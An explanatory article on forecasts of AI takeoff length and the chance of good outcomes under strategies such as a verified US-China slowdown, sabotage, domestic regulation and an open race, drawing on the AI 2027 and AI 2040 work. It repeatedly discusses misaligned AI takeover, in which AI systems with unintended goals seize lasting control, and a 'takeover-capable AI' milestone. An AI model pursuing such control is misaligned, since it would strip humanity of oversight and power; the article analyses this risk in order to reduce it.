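# Estimating AI takeoff length and the chance of a good outcome under different strategies

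## What do takeoff length and a good outcome mean?

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that matches skilled people at some important kind of work to AI that far exceeds them at nearly everything. Forecasters estimate how many months or years the transition would take, and how likely it is to turn out well for the world if governments and companies follow one strategy rather than another. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so these estimates are judgements, some of which rest partly on mathematical models.

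The best-known set appeared in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2040* is both a scenario, meaning a story with dates about how the world might handle AI, and a policy proposal. It recommends that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and compares this with sabotage of a rival, a short slowdown by the leading company, an open race and an indefinite halt.

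### Takeoff length

Takeoff length is the calendar time between two named levels of AI capability. It differs from a "timeline", which is a forecast of when some level will arrive, so a forecaster can expect advanced AI to arrive late and still expect a short takeoff. But people use the term loosely, and in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) "takeoff" means a single event, the full automation of AI research. Kokotajlo's middle estimate for that event was the end of 2028.

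An estimate of takeoff length has to name both the starting and the ending level of capability, because the same forecast can give very different lengths for different levels. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) supposes that AI able to do the work of the best human coders, only faster and more cheaply, arrives in March 2027. Its middle estimates then put AI that does the whole job of the best researchers in July 2027, AI vastly better than those researchers in November 2027, and superintelligence in April 2028. The takeoff therefore lasts four, eight or thirteen months, depending on which level marks its end. The forecast accompanied the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), and people who quote its takeoff of "about a year" mean the thirteen-month span.

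Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them, and that there is enough computing power to replace all the workers concerned. This measure covers the whole economy, whereas the one in *AI 2027* starts within a single industry, AI research. The *AI 2027* measure also ends later, when AI is much better than the best humans. A "three-year takeoff" by one measure and a "one-year takeoff" by the other therefore cover different periods and aren't directly comparable.

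*AI 2040* compares strategies using another pair of levels, from an automated coder to takeover-capable AI. Most of the current definitions come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Plainer wordings appear in two later updates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Level | Definition | Source |
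|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland |
| Automated coder (AC) | The leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Lifland and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
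| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI stands twice as far above the company's best human researcher as that person stands above the median one | AI Futures Project |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| Takeover-capable AI | AI could take control from humanity if it tried | AI Futures Project |
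| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |

In the definition of the superintelligent AI researcher, "twice as far" refers to a logarithmic scale: if the best researcher is worth four median ones, the superintelligent AI researcher is worth sixteen of the best. The two coder levels differ because a company could prefer AI to its engineers well before it can run coders at thirty times human speed, so a takeoff measured from the automated coder may start earlier. Takeover-capable AI is an unusual milestone because it depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI. Better computer security could delay it even if the AI stayed the same.

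All of these levels concern what AI can do. Davidson separates this "capabilities takeoff" from an "impact takeoff", the time from AI's first significant effect on the world to a transformative one. Impact takeoff could be slower than capabilities takeoff if regulation keeps advanced AI out of the economy for decades, or faster if regulation keeps AI's effects near zero until a misaligned system suddenly seizes power. Economists' measures suit impact takeoff. Davidson uses the time from 5% to 20% annual growth in world output. He also discusses a test from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Davidson concedes that the start and end points of any elapsed-time measure are "pretty arbitrary".

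### Distance and speed

The length of a takeoff depends on how much AI must improve to get from the first level to the second, and on how fast it improves. Forecasters often measure this improvement in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its chips and finds algorithms that need a third of the computing power for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. Lifland and colleagues estimate the effective compute needed to reach the automated coder from evidence such as the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete.

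The speed depends in turn on how much AI helps to build better AI. The AI research and development (R&D) speedup is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with humans alone. At a speedup of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it otherwise would in five. The speedup for research as a whole can be far smaller than the speedup for one part of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold but research only fivefold, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide which to run next.

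In November 2026 METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to an AI speedup of about 1.7. Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's findings with this threshold and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Comparing such figures with the fivefold guess requires caution, because Kokotajlo and Lifland hold computing power fixed and count only better software, while Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress.

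### Four outcomes

"Good outcome" is as hard to define as "takeoff". Globaia's *How It Could Go* collects public statements of "p(doom)", informal shorthand for the probability someone gives to advanced AI ending badly, and sorts them into at least four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports two very different estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field: he has called 10% a reasonable figure for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and has also put the "existential threat" above 50%. These figures may not conflict, because the second has no date and refers to a vaguer event.

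Human extinction means that everyone dies. A misaligned takeover means that AI systems with goals their developers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity. These outcomes overlap, but an AI in control might leave people alive, and people might use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone without any AI taking control. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the overlap is nearly complete. They expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to have the wrong goals, and they expect extinction to follow.

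A future without an AI takeover can still be bad, for example if there is a worldwide dictatorship or a ruinous war. *AI 2040* takes dictatorship very seriously, arguing that even if companies succeed in aligning their AIs, meaning that the AIs pursue the goals their developers intend, a tiny group or a single person would effectively control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. If so, a technique that makes AI reliably obedient lowers the chance of a misaligned takeover but does not, by itself, change who gives the orders.

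The *AI 2040* comparison uses "great future" to mean a very good long-run outcome, which requires more than avoiding takeover. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* also treats the value of the future after takeover risk has fallen as a separate question. The probabilities of misaligned takeover and a great future therefore need not add up to 100%. Someone might give 30% to takeover and 40% to a great future, leaving 30% for all other outcomes, from tyranny to a future that is tolerable but not great. A plan that cut the chance of takeover by ten points would not necessarily raise the chance of a great future by ten points.

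A longer takeoff should leave more time to find and fix faults. Davidson points to the interval between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and to the chance to study systems that resemble dangerous ones before the dangerous ones exist. A slow takeoff also gives other developers time to catch up, so that no single one dominates. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. But the extra years help only if people spend them on safety, if weaker systems show the faults that stronger ones will have, and if alignment can be solved with effort in the time available. Kokotajlo thinks this last condition probably holds. A longer takeoff also gives half-finished AI more time to upset the military balance, which could make matters worse.

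### What the probabilities mean

"A 30% chance of takeover" is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a particular person, with particular evidence, expects the event. It cannot be a frequency over many trials, because superintelligence would arrive only once, if at all. A forecaster who believes the 30% figure should consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if takeover occurs, though this test works less well for extinction, since nobody would be left to collect. A single outcome can hardly prove the figure wrong, but critics can check whether the forecaster's figures are consistent with one another and whether, over many forecasts of other things, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happened.

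A published figure may be a person's belief even when a model was used. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model, with Eli Lifland's inputs, gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

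Lifland's median, the value he thinks the truth is equally likely to fall below or above, is between one and three years, since he put 30% below one year and 60% below three. An 80% interval leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of a forecaster's belief. Lifland's interval at that time for the date of full coding automation ran from mid-2027 to 2085, with a median of mid-2032, so it extended five years before the median and more than fifty after it. Such lopsided beliefs are common in this field, and they make the median differ from the most likely single year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year when they published *AI 2027*, but their medians were somewhat later. Forecasters can also change their minds. By November 2026, Lifland and his co-authors expected superhuman AI researchers, a more demanding level than full coding automation, during 2027 unless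 somebody deliberately slowed down.

Comparisons of strategies use conditional probabilities, the chance of one thing if another happens. These are easy to mix up. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that governments adopt a certain treaty, and thinks that if they do, they are equally likely to carry it out well or badly. She puts the chance of a good outcome at 80% if they carry it out well and 30% if they carry it out badly, which averages to 55% if they adopt it at all. If asked for the treaty's chances, she could honestly answer 10% (the chance that it is adopted), 55% (the chance of a good outcome if it is adopted) or 80% (the chance of a good outcome if it is adopted and carried out well).

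The scenario in *AI 2040* is of the 80% kind. It assumes successful, if imperfect, implementation, which it presents as a recommendation, and it predicts only the effects that follow. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the scenario as one in which America "makes only good choices". The chance of adoption is a separate estimate, which Kokotajlo has already changed, according to Lawfare.

Suppose also that the forecaster expects a good outcome with probability 35% without the treaty. The treaty would not necessarily cause the 20-point gap between 55% and 35%, since governments able to agree on one are probably more alarmed and more competent than others, and might have done better anyway. Her overall chance of a good outcome is 37% (a tenth of 55% plus nine tenths of 35%). If the treaty does cause the whole gap, a campaign that raises the chance of adoption from 10% to 11% raises the overall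 chance to 37.2%. If the same campaign also lowers the chance of a good outcome without the treaty to 34%, the overall chance falls to about 36.3%. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) objects on similar grounds to activists who, in his view, would give up a decent fallback for a tiny improvement in the odds of a global pause.

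## What numbers have been published for each strategy?

Two sets of estimates compare a range of strategies. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published the first in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), nine months before *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote. The second, fuller set is in *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement to *AI 2040* by Eli Lifland, who managed the project. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's definitions and figures as of late October 2026. Greenblatt and Lifland both label their plans with letters, but the same letter can stand for different plans in the two sets.

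### The plans in *AI 2040*

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the new president chooses a course in 2029. The AI Futures Project presents the alternatives to Plan A as "the main ways the US could respond (or not)".

Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down, check each other's compliance, and make nearly all AI research public. In the scenario, they start by declaring their large chip purchases, letting in each other's inspectors, and pausing all new training runs. Companies can keep running their existing models.

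Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme to widen its own lead and spends the extra time on safety. Lifland separately scores a "kinetic" version, which includes physical attacks, and a "cyber" version, which relies on hacking and disrupting supply chains.

In Plan C+, the US government regulates its own companies so that they slow down for at least two months. It may also use measures such as export controls to hold China back, but the plan involves no sabotage. In Plan C, the leading company slows down for at least a month without such regulation, using up part of its lead.

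Plan D is a race in which companies automate AI research at nearly full speed while devoting at least 1% of their resources to safety. If they devote less, Lifland calls it Plan E, which is worse. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the writer Zvi describes Plan D as the path the world is mostly still on.

Under Plan S, governments halt progress at the frontier for at least a few years.

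These definitions set low thresholds, so some of the plans differ only slightly. A five-week pause by a leading company could move the world from Plan D to Plan C. In August 2026 the *AI 2040* team wrote that it might be good to start with domestic regulation and then try to extend it into an international agreement, and Kokotajlo took the same view in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A country that did this would begin with something like Plan C+ and end with something like Plan A, and a forecaster would have to decide which plan to count it as.

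### Lifland's estimates

The takeoff lengths and outcome probabilities below are Lifland's medians. The last column gives the lowest and highest odds from five of the scenario's six authors: Lifland, Kokotajlo, Greenblatt, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. All figures are as Hamamoto reports them.

| Plan | Takeoff length (start: automated coder; end: takeover-capable AI) | Misaligned takeover avoided | Great future | Odds of the plan happening, from five authors |
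|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | about 3 years (kinetic) or 2 years (cyber) | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slowdown by domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: slowdown by the leading company | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland assumes that somebody attempts the plan from early 2029, and his medians are the middle values across the ways they might carry it out. So his 72% for Plan A is closer in kind to the 55% in the treaty example, which allowed for both good and bad implementation. It is not the chance that the plan works if everyone carries it out well, as they more or less do in the scenario.

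The same conditions partly explain why "about 6 years" is much shorter than the decade or more that people associate with Plan A. In the scenario, the deal comes in 2029, developers pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts in every field, and careful development toward superintelligence resumes only in 2040. Lifland's six years run from the automated coder to takeover-capable AI. His estimate also covers less competent versions of the plan, presumably including some in which the deal collapses early.

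Hamamoto quotes Lifland's warning that he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. Lifland does stand by the broader finding that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D. The gaps between the figures fit this. Plan A is 22 percentage points ahead of Plan B on avoiding takeover, but only five points separate B from C+, and another five separate C+ from C. If every figure could be off by up to ten points, Plan A would still come first on this measure, but B, C+ and C could fall in any order, and C could even drop below D. Anyone who cites the table to show that sabotage is safer than domestic regulation is therefore relying on a difference that Lifland doesn't vouch for.

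The chance of a great future is well below the chance of avoiding takeover under every plan. If we assume that a misaligned takeover rules out a great future, we can divide the first chance by the second to estimate how likely a great future is once humanity avoids takeover. This gives about 58% for Plan A, 50% for B, 56% for C+, 50% for C and 40% for D. These figures are approximate because they come from dividing medians rather than averages. A great future is 4.2 times as likely under Plan A as under Plan D, mostly because humanity is 2.9 times as likely to avoid takeover. If it does, a great future is also about 1.5 times as likely under Plan A. Plan A still leaves a 30% chance that humanity avoids takeover but misses a great future.

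Plan B has a takeoff up to twice as long as Plan C+ and a slightly better chance of avoiding takeover, but both plans have a 25% chance of a great future. This is consistent with the authors' worries about Plan B. In the Plan B chapter, the government merges the work of the big American laboratories into one project under the president's ultimate control, the rivalry with China escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president must choose between handing over to the AIs and moving towards war. Sabotage might buy time for safety research, but it would also make war and dictatorship more likely. The authors call even a well-executed Plan B "significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S".

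The benefit of extra time also varies across the table. Going from Plan D to Plan C+ adds about half a year to takeoff and 20 percentage points to the chance of avoiding takeover. Going from the kinetic Plan B to Plan A adds about three years and 22 points. But the plans differ in much besides length. Lifland also expects Plan A to involve a million researcher-years of safety work, against 200 under Plan D, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more time from that of more people.

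The table has no row for Plan S, although the authors say it "might be better than Plan A" and put it first in the supplement among the plans that might compete with Plan A. Their odds include it under "Other". They prefer Plan A mainly because they think a halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade into another dangerous race, with less safety research done in the meantime. So the table supports a preference for Plan A over B, C+, C and D, but it doesn't compare a slowdown with a halt.

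### How likely the authors think each plan is

All five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely. Larsen puts it at 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean at 30%, Greenblatt at 28% and Lifland at 25%. All except Larsen therefore think Plan D probably won't happen, though they disagree about what will happen instead.

The range for Plan A is 3% to 15%. The summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives a slightly higher range, 5% to 20%, but for Plan A "or something like it", a broader event that ought to be more likely. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Greenblatt wrote that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile. This was partly because a poor or incomplete version would still help, since verification and very strong transparency would "go pretty far" by themselves.

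These odds are separate from the 42% in the table. Hamamoto first described the 42% as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success, but later corrected that to Lifland's median chance of a great future if somebody attempts the plan. Multiplying 42% by the lowest and highest odds of adoption gives a chance of about 1% to 6% that somebody attempts Plan A and a great future follows.

The early-2029 starting date also fits newer forecasts poorly. In the scenario's Plan D chapter, the automated coder arrives in early 2030 and superintelligence in early 2031, so a president who acts in early 2029 has about a year before takeoff starts. Barring a deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If they are right, a one-year takeoff like Plan D's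 could be over before early 2029. Lifland's figures would then apply to a decision made too late, and it isn't obvious how to adjust them for a government that acts sooner but has had less time to prepare.

### Greenblatt's earlier estimates

In 2025, Greenblatt arranged the plans by how much political will they need and how much time for safety work it would allow. Plan A needs the most political will, and Plan E needs almost none. Lifland sorts plans more by what the United States does, especially about China.

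| Letter | Greenblatt, 2025 | *AI 2040*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation gives ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff | The US and China verify a slowdown and open up their research |
| B | The US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work | The US sabotages China to gain time for safety work |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on the problem | The leading company slows down for at least a month |
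| D | A small team inside a company works with little support and limited computing power | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources on safety |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Companies race, with less than 1% on safety |

The two versions of Plan C are fairly similar, but Plan B has changed a good deal. Its defining feature was the time the government secured in the 2025 version and is the sabotage in the 2026 version. Greenblatt has no counterpart to Plan C+ or Plan S.

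Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under his Plan A to 75% under his Plan E. Lifland estimates the chance of avoiding takeover, which would be 93% and 25% by Greenblatt's figures. Lifland's figure for Plan D is also 25%, so he considers a race with some spending on safety about as dangerous as Greenblatt considered a world with almost no safety effort.

At the optimistic end, Greenblatt's 93% is far above Lifland's 72%. It is also higher than every figure in the 2026 set, where no author puts the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A above 81%. Much of the gap between Greenblatt's figure and the 2026 ones could be because his 2025 plan starts from strong cooperation and a full ten years, while the 2026 figures cover attempts of varying quality. He may also have become more pessimistic.

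The two works also give different advice. Greenblatt concluded from his odds and risk levels that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, and he stressed the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A to American policymakers. Both recommendations are compatible with believing that Plan A is the safest plan and one of the least likely. Someone choosing where to work needs to know how much their effort could improve each plan or make a better plan more likely, which a list of risks by plan doesn't show.

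### A weighted average

The calculation in the treaty example also works for five plans. The overall chance of a good outcome is the sum of each plan's probability multiplied by the chance of a good outcome under that plan.

The published odds are ranges, but we need a single number for each plan to do the calculation. The simplest choice is the midpoint, which for Plan A is 9%, halfway between 3% and 15%. The five midpoints add up to 89.5%, and the rest belongs to Plan S and everything else outside the table. Dividing each midpoint by 0.895 rescales them to add up to 100%.

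| Plan | Midpoint of odds | Rescaled weight | Contribution to avoiding takeover | Contribution to a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 10.1% | 7.2 points | 4.2 points |
| B | 11.5% | 12.8% | 6.4 points | 3.2 points |
| C+ | 16.5% | 18.4% | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| C | 15% | 16.8% | 6.7 points | 3.4 points |
| D | 37.5% | 41.9% | 10.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Total | 89.5% | 100% | about 39% | about 20% |

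The overall chance of avoiding takeover is about 39%, and the overall chance of a great future is about 20%. Both are lower than Lifland's figures for every plan except D, because Plan D has more than four times the weight of Plan A.

This calculation only illustrates the method. The weights come from the extremes of five people's opinions and the outcomes come from Lifland alone, so 39% isn't necessarily what any of the authors believes. A proper version would combine each author's odds with that author's own outcome estimates, giving five answers.

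Some of the other shortcuts have a fairly small effect. The midpoint for Plan D is 37.5%, but the average of the five authors' figures is 32.6%, because Larsen's 50% raises the top of the range. Using the average for Plan D raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 39% to 40%. The most pessimistic combination of odds within the authors' ranges gives a 33% chance, and the most optimistic gives 44%.

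Rescaling has a larger effect. It assumes that the missing 10.5% is, on average, as safe as the plans in the table. The overall chance of avoiding takeover would be 35% if takeover were certain in all those cases and 46% if it were impossible. Someone who thinks Plan S is both safe and reasonably likely should therefore expect a better chance than 39%.

Medians are also the wrong input for a weighted average, which needs means. Suppose a plan could be carried out in three equally likely ways, with chances of success of 80%, 72% and 20%. The median is 72%, but the plan's overall chance of success is the mean, about 57%. If Plan A usually goes fairly well but occasionally goes very badly, Lifland's 72% is too high to use in the average.

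With these figures, moving ten points of weight from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 4.7 points and the chance of a great future by 3.2 points. An advocate could credit a campaign with those gains only if the campaign caused that shift and, as with the treaty, the plan itself causes the difference in outcomes.

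## How is takeoff length estimated from milestones and speedups?

*AI 2027* estimates a takeoff of about a year by dividing the amount of research required by the speed at which AI would do it. Kokotajlo and Lifland split the route from superhuman coder to superintelligence into three gaps, with the superhuman AI researcher and the superintelligent AI researcher as the milestones in between. For each gap, they guessed a human-only time, which is how long a fixed group of human researchers would take to cross it with a fixed supply of chips and no help from AI. They then guessed the AI R&D speedup at each milestone, let the speedup rise as the work proceeds, and calculated the calendar time for each gap. They simulated this many times, drawing different human-only times from their ranges, and added up the calendar times for the three gaps.

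Lifland gave the simplest version of the calculation in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. At a speedup of 5, work that would take humans alone three years takes three fifths of a year. He said this division is valid even though research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, because the speedup compares AI and humans working from the same starting point. The growing difficulty is instead included in the human-only times, which lengthen from 4 years to 19 and then 95.

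### A worked example

Suppose humans alone would need 4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and the speedup rises from 5 to 25 on the way. The gap would take almost ten months at a constant speedup of 5 and about two months at a constant 25, so the actual time is somewhere between those two figures.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's interpolation is exponential, so equal steps of progress multiply the speedup by equal factors. The speedup reaches about 7.5 after the first human-year of work, 11 after the second, 17 after the third and 25 at the end. The four human-years therefore take about 2.0, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 months, for a total of just under five months, or 0.4 years.

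For a human-only time H and a speedup that rises from a to b, the general formula is:

calendar time = (H / a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the example gives 4/5 × (1 − 1/5) / ln 5 ≈ 0.40 years. Tripling H triples the answer to 1.2 years, and halving both speedups doubles it to 0.8 years. The starting speedup matters more than the final one because AI does the early work at the slowest pace. Halving only the starting speedup, from 5 to 2.5, raises the answer to 0.63 years, while doubling only the final speedup, from 25 to 50, lowers it to 0.31 years.

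The same formula reproduces the published medians:

| Gap | Human-only time (80% interval) | Speedup, start to end | Calendar time by the formula | Published median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.34 years | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) |
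| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |

In the top row, the 15% chance of no gap lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to 3.4, so the formula gives 0.34 years instead of 0.40. The middle row confirms that the speedup rises with progress rather than calendar time, since an exponential rise over calendar time would give only 0.19 years. The 56 in that row probably has a misplaced decimal point, because a human-only time of 380 years gives about 6 calendar years, which fits the latest date in the paper's interval for that milestone, 2034.

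The three medians add up to less than ten months, but the forecast's median for the whole takeoff is thirteen. The medians of skewed distributions don't add up to the median of the total, because a gap can run years over its median but only a few months under it. The scenario is faster than the forecast and reaches superintelligence nine months after the superhuman coder. The team had fixed the scenario's dates before they stopped adjusting the forecast, and Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff numbers had influenced the spacing of the milestones but were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

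### Where the human-only times come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned probabilities to four cases for the gap between coder and researcher. They gave 15% to there being no gap, because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for AI, and an AI that has mastered coding may turn out to have mastered research too. They gave 25% to a need for new training environments that use no more computing power than those for coding, which humans might take 2 years to build. They split the other 60% equally between a need for training that uses much more computing power and a need for a real scientific advance, such as AI that learns from less data. They guessed about 5 years for either, because the field had overcome similar obstacles in years rather than decades.

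They calculated the other two times from a rule of diminishing returns, in which each doubling of all the research done so far improves AI researchers by the same factor. The gap between a superhuman and a superintelligent AI researcher is defined as twice the gap between the company's median and best researchers, so crossing it should take twice as many doublings as getting from an AI that matches the median researcher to the superhuman one. They assumed that humans would have done 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matched the median researcher, and would need 5 more years to reach the superhuman AI researcher. Those 5 years multiply the total by 1.5. Multiplying by 1.5 twice more takes the total from 15 years to about 34, so humans would need about 19 more years to get from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one.

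The estimate depends almost entirely on the guess of 5 years. If the guess were 10, the same arithmetic would give 60 years instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a range of 1 to 25 years, which the rule converts to the 2.3 to 380 years in the table.

For the final gap, they guessed that superintelligence is 1.5 jumps beyond a superintelligent AI researcher, where one jump is the gap between a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent one. Somewhat less than one jump covers getting that far ahead of the whole field instead of one company's staff. About half a jump covers extending the ability from AI research to every other cognitive task, and the rest is a small upward adjustment. Their range was 0.3 to 7.5 jumps. Because the required research grows exponentially with the number of jumps, the upper estimate of the time humans alone would need was a million years, which they thought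 was probably too high.

### Where the speedups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speedup of 5 for superhuman coders by multiplying guesses. They supposed that a company with nearly unlimited coding labour could concentrate its chips on the most valuable project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer experiments (1.2 to 2) and design richer ones (1.1 to 1.5). After a small reduction because copies of one AI share blind spots, the product was 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

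The same kind of list for superhuman AI researchers gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They settled on 25 after two other methods gave 26 and 24, and these drew on surveys:

- **Adjusting for compute.** Six AI safety researchers said, at the median, that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier companies and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. (Their formula actually gives 26%, a slip that matters little.) Researchers who think 30 times as fast on the same chips would then make progress about 7 times as fast. Further factors for greater numbers, greater skill and lost diversity brought this to 26.
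- **Asking directly.** An earlier survey asked five current or former employees of frontier companies how fast progress would be with 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Answers ran from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, averaging about 5. Doubling that to count software progress alone, and adjusting for skill, gave 24.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks because both include a factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. That factor comes from a single survey of eight of the authors' friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The speedup of 250 is also based on their answers. They thought research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone's "research taste" (their skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) rose from the median to the best. Two such steps multiply the speedup by about 10, from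 25 to 250. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied by a further 8, after reducing a larger figure to account for diminishing returns.

The only data behind the speedups are a few people's answers to hypothetical questions, and the human-only times lack even that. Actual measurements, if they existed, would cover only the low end of the scale. METR's *Simpler AI timelines model* (2026) assumes a speedup of between 1.33 and 2 for January 2026, and Lifland and his colleagues' later figure of 1.7 for Anthropic is still well short of 5. Even these low values are becoming hard to check. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, said that METR was struggling to measure AI's effect on productivity because people no longer want to work without it.

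Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated the first two gaps. Four of them put the gap between coder and researcher at 0.55 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. Three of them estimated the gap from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher. They expected it to take 11.5 years with humans alone, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but 1 calendar year rather than 0.3, so they must have expected much smaller speedups. The differences in human-only time and speedup partly cancel, so comparing only the calendar times would hide much of the disagreement.

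### Objections and replies

Nobody can observe how long humans would take to build a superintelligent AI researcher without AI's help, because humans have never done it and the companies that might do it already use AI in their research. Lifland told AXRP that this was the method's biggest weakness, since it is hard to know even how to ask people for such an estimate. Kokotajlo supplied some of the estimates, and Lifland extrapolated from them to later milestones.

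In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman argued that the forecast is a chain of guesses, each dependent on the one before, so the end result deserves much less confidence than any single step. He also expected the work to overrun, as complicated projects usually do. In one reply, the forecasters accepted that as a reasonable criticism. In another, one of them said such caution would have misled him in the past, because his median date for human-level AI had moved from about 2060 to 2031 in three years.

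Newman's title refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a tenth of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can't go more than ten times as fast, however quickly the rest gets done. A speedup of 2,000 is therefore possible only if almost all of the work can be sped up. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already argued that an AI which chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress without running any of them faster. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman quotes Ryan Greenblatt's reply that each milestone already includes whatever skill would otherwise hold research back, so an AI that still left some slow but essential research task to people would not yet count as a superhuman AI researcher.

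Newman accepted this and withdrew the objection. But under the broad definition, a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at nearly everything, so 4 years may be too little for humans to build one, and Newman said he might now raise his own estimate. Anyone who defends the speedups by making the milestones more demanding should be ready to lengthen the human-only times too. A commenter on Newman's original post thought both inputs were too high and, on balance, expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

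Computing power is a bottleneck that is harder to rule out by definition. Experiments need chips as well as labour, so even a million tireless researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this, so in their estimate thinking 30 times as fast gives a speedup of only 7. To reach speedups in the hundreds, they rely on research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. They argue that taste varies widely among people, with no sign of levelling off at the top, and that the best AI could exceed the best human at least a thousandfold. That extrapolates far beyond human experience. The estimate is also sensitive to the survey answer. If the best researchers' taste were worth 2 times the median's instead of 3.25, the speedup of 250 would fall to 100. If the final speedup fell correspondingly to 800, the last two gaps would take about 0.8 years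 instead of 0.46.

The final half-jump, from AI research to everything else, had the least support. Lifland conceded in reply to Newman's post that they hadn't justified it thoroughly. He argued that an AI able to carry out long, varied research projects would have general skills that transfer to other fields, and could pick up the remaining knowledge quickly.

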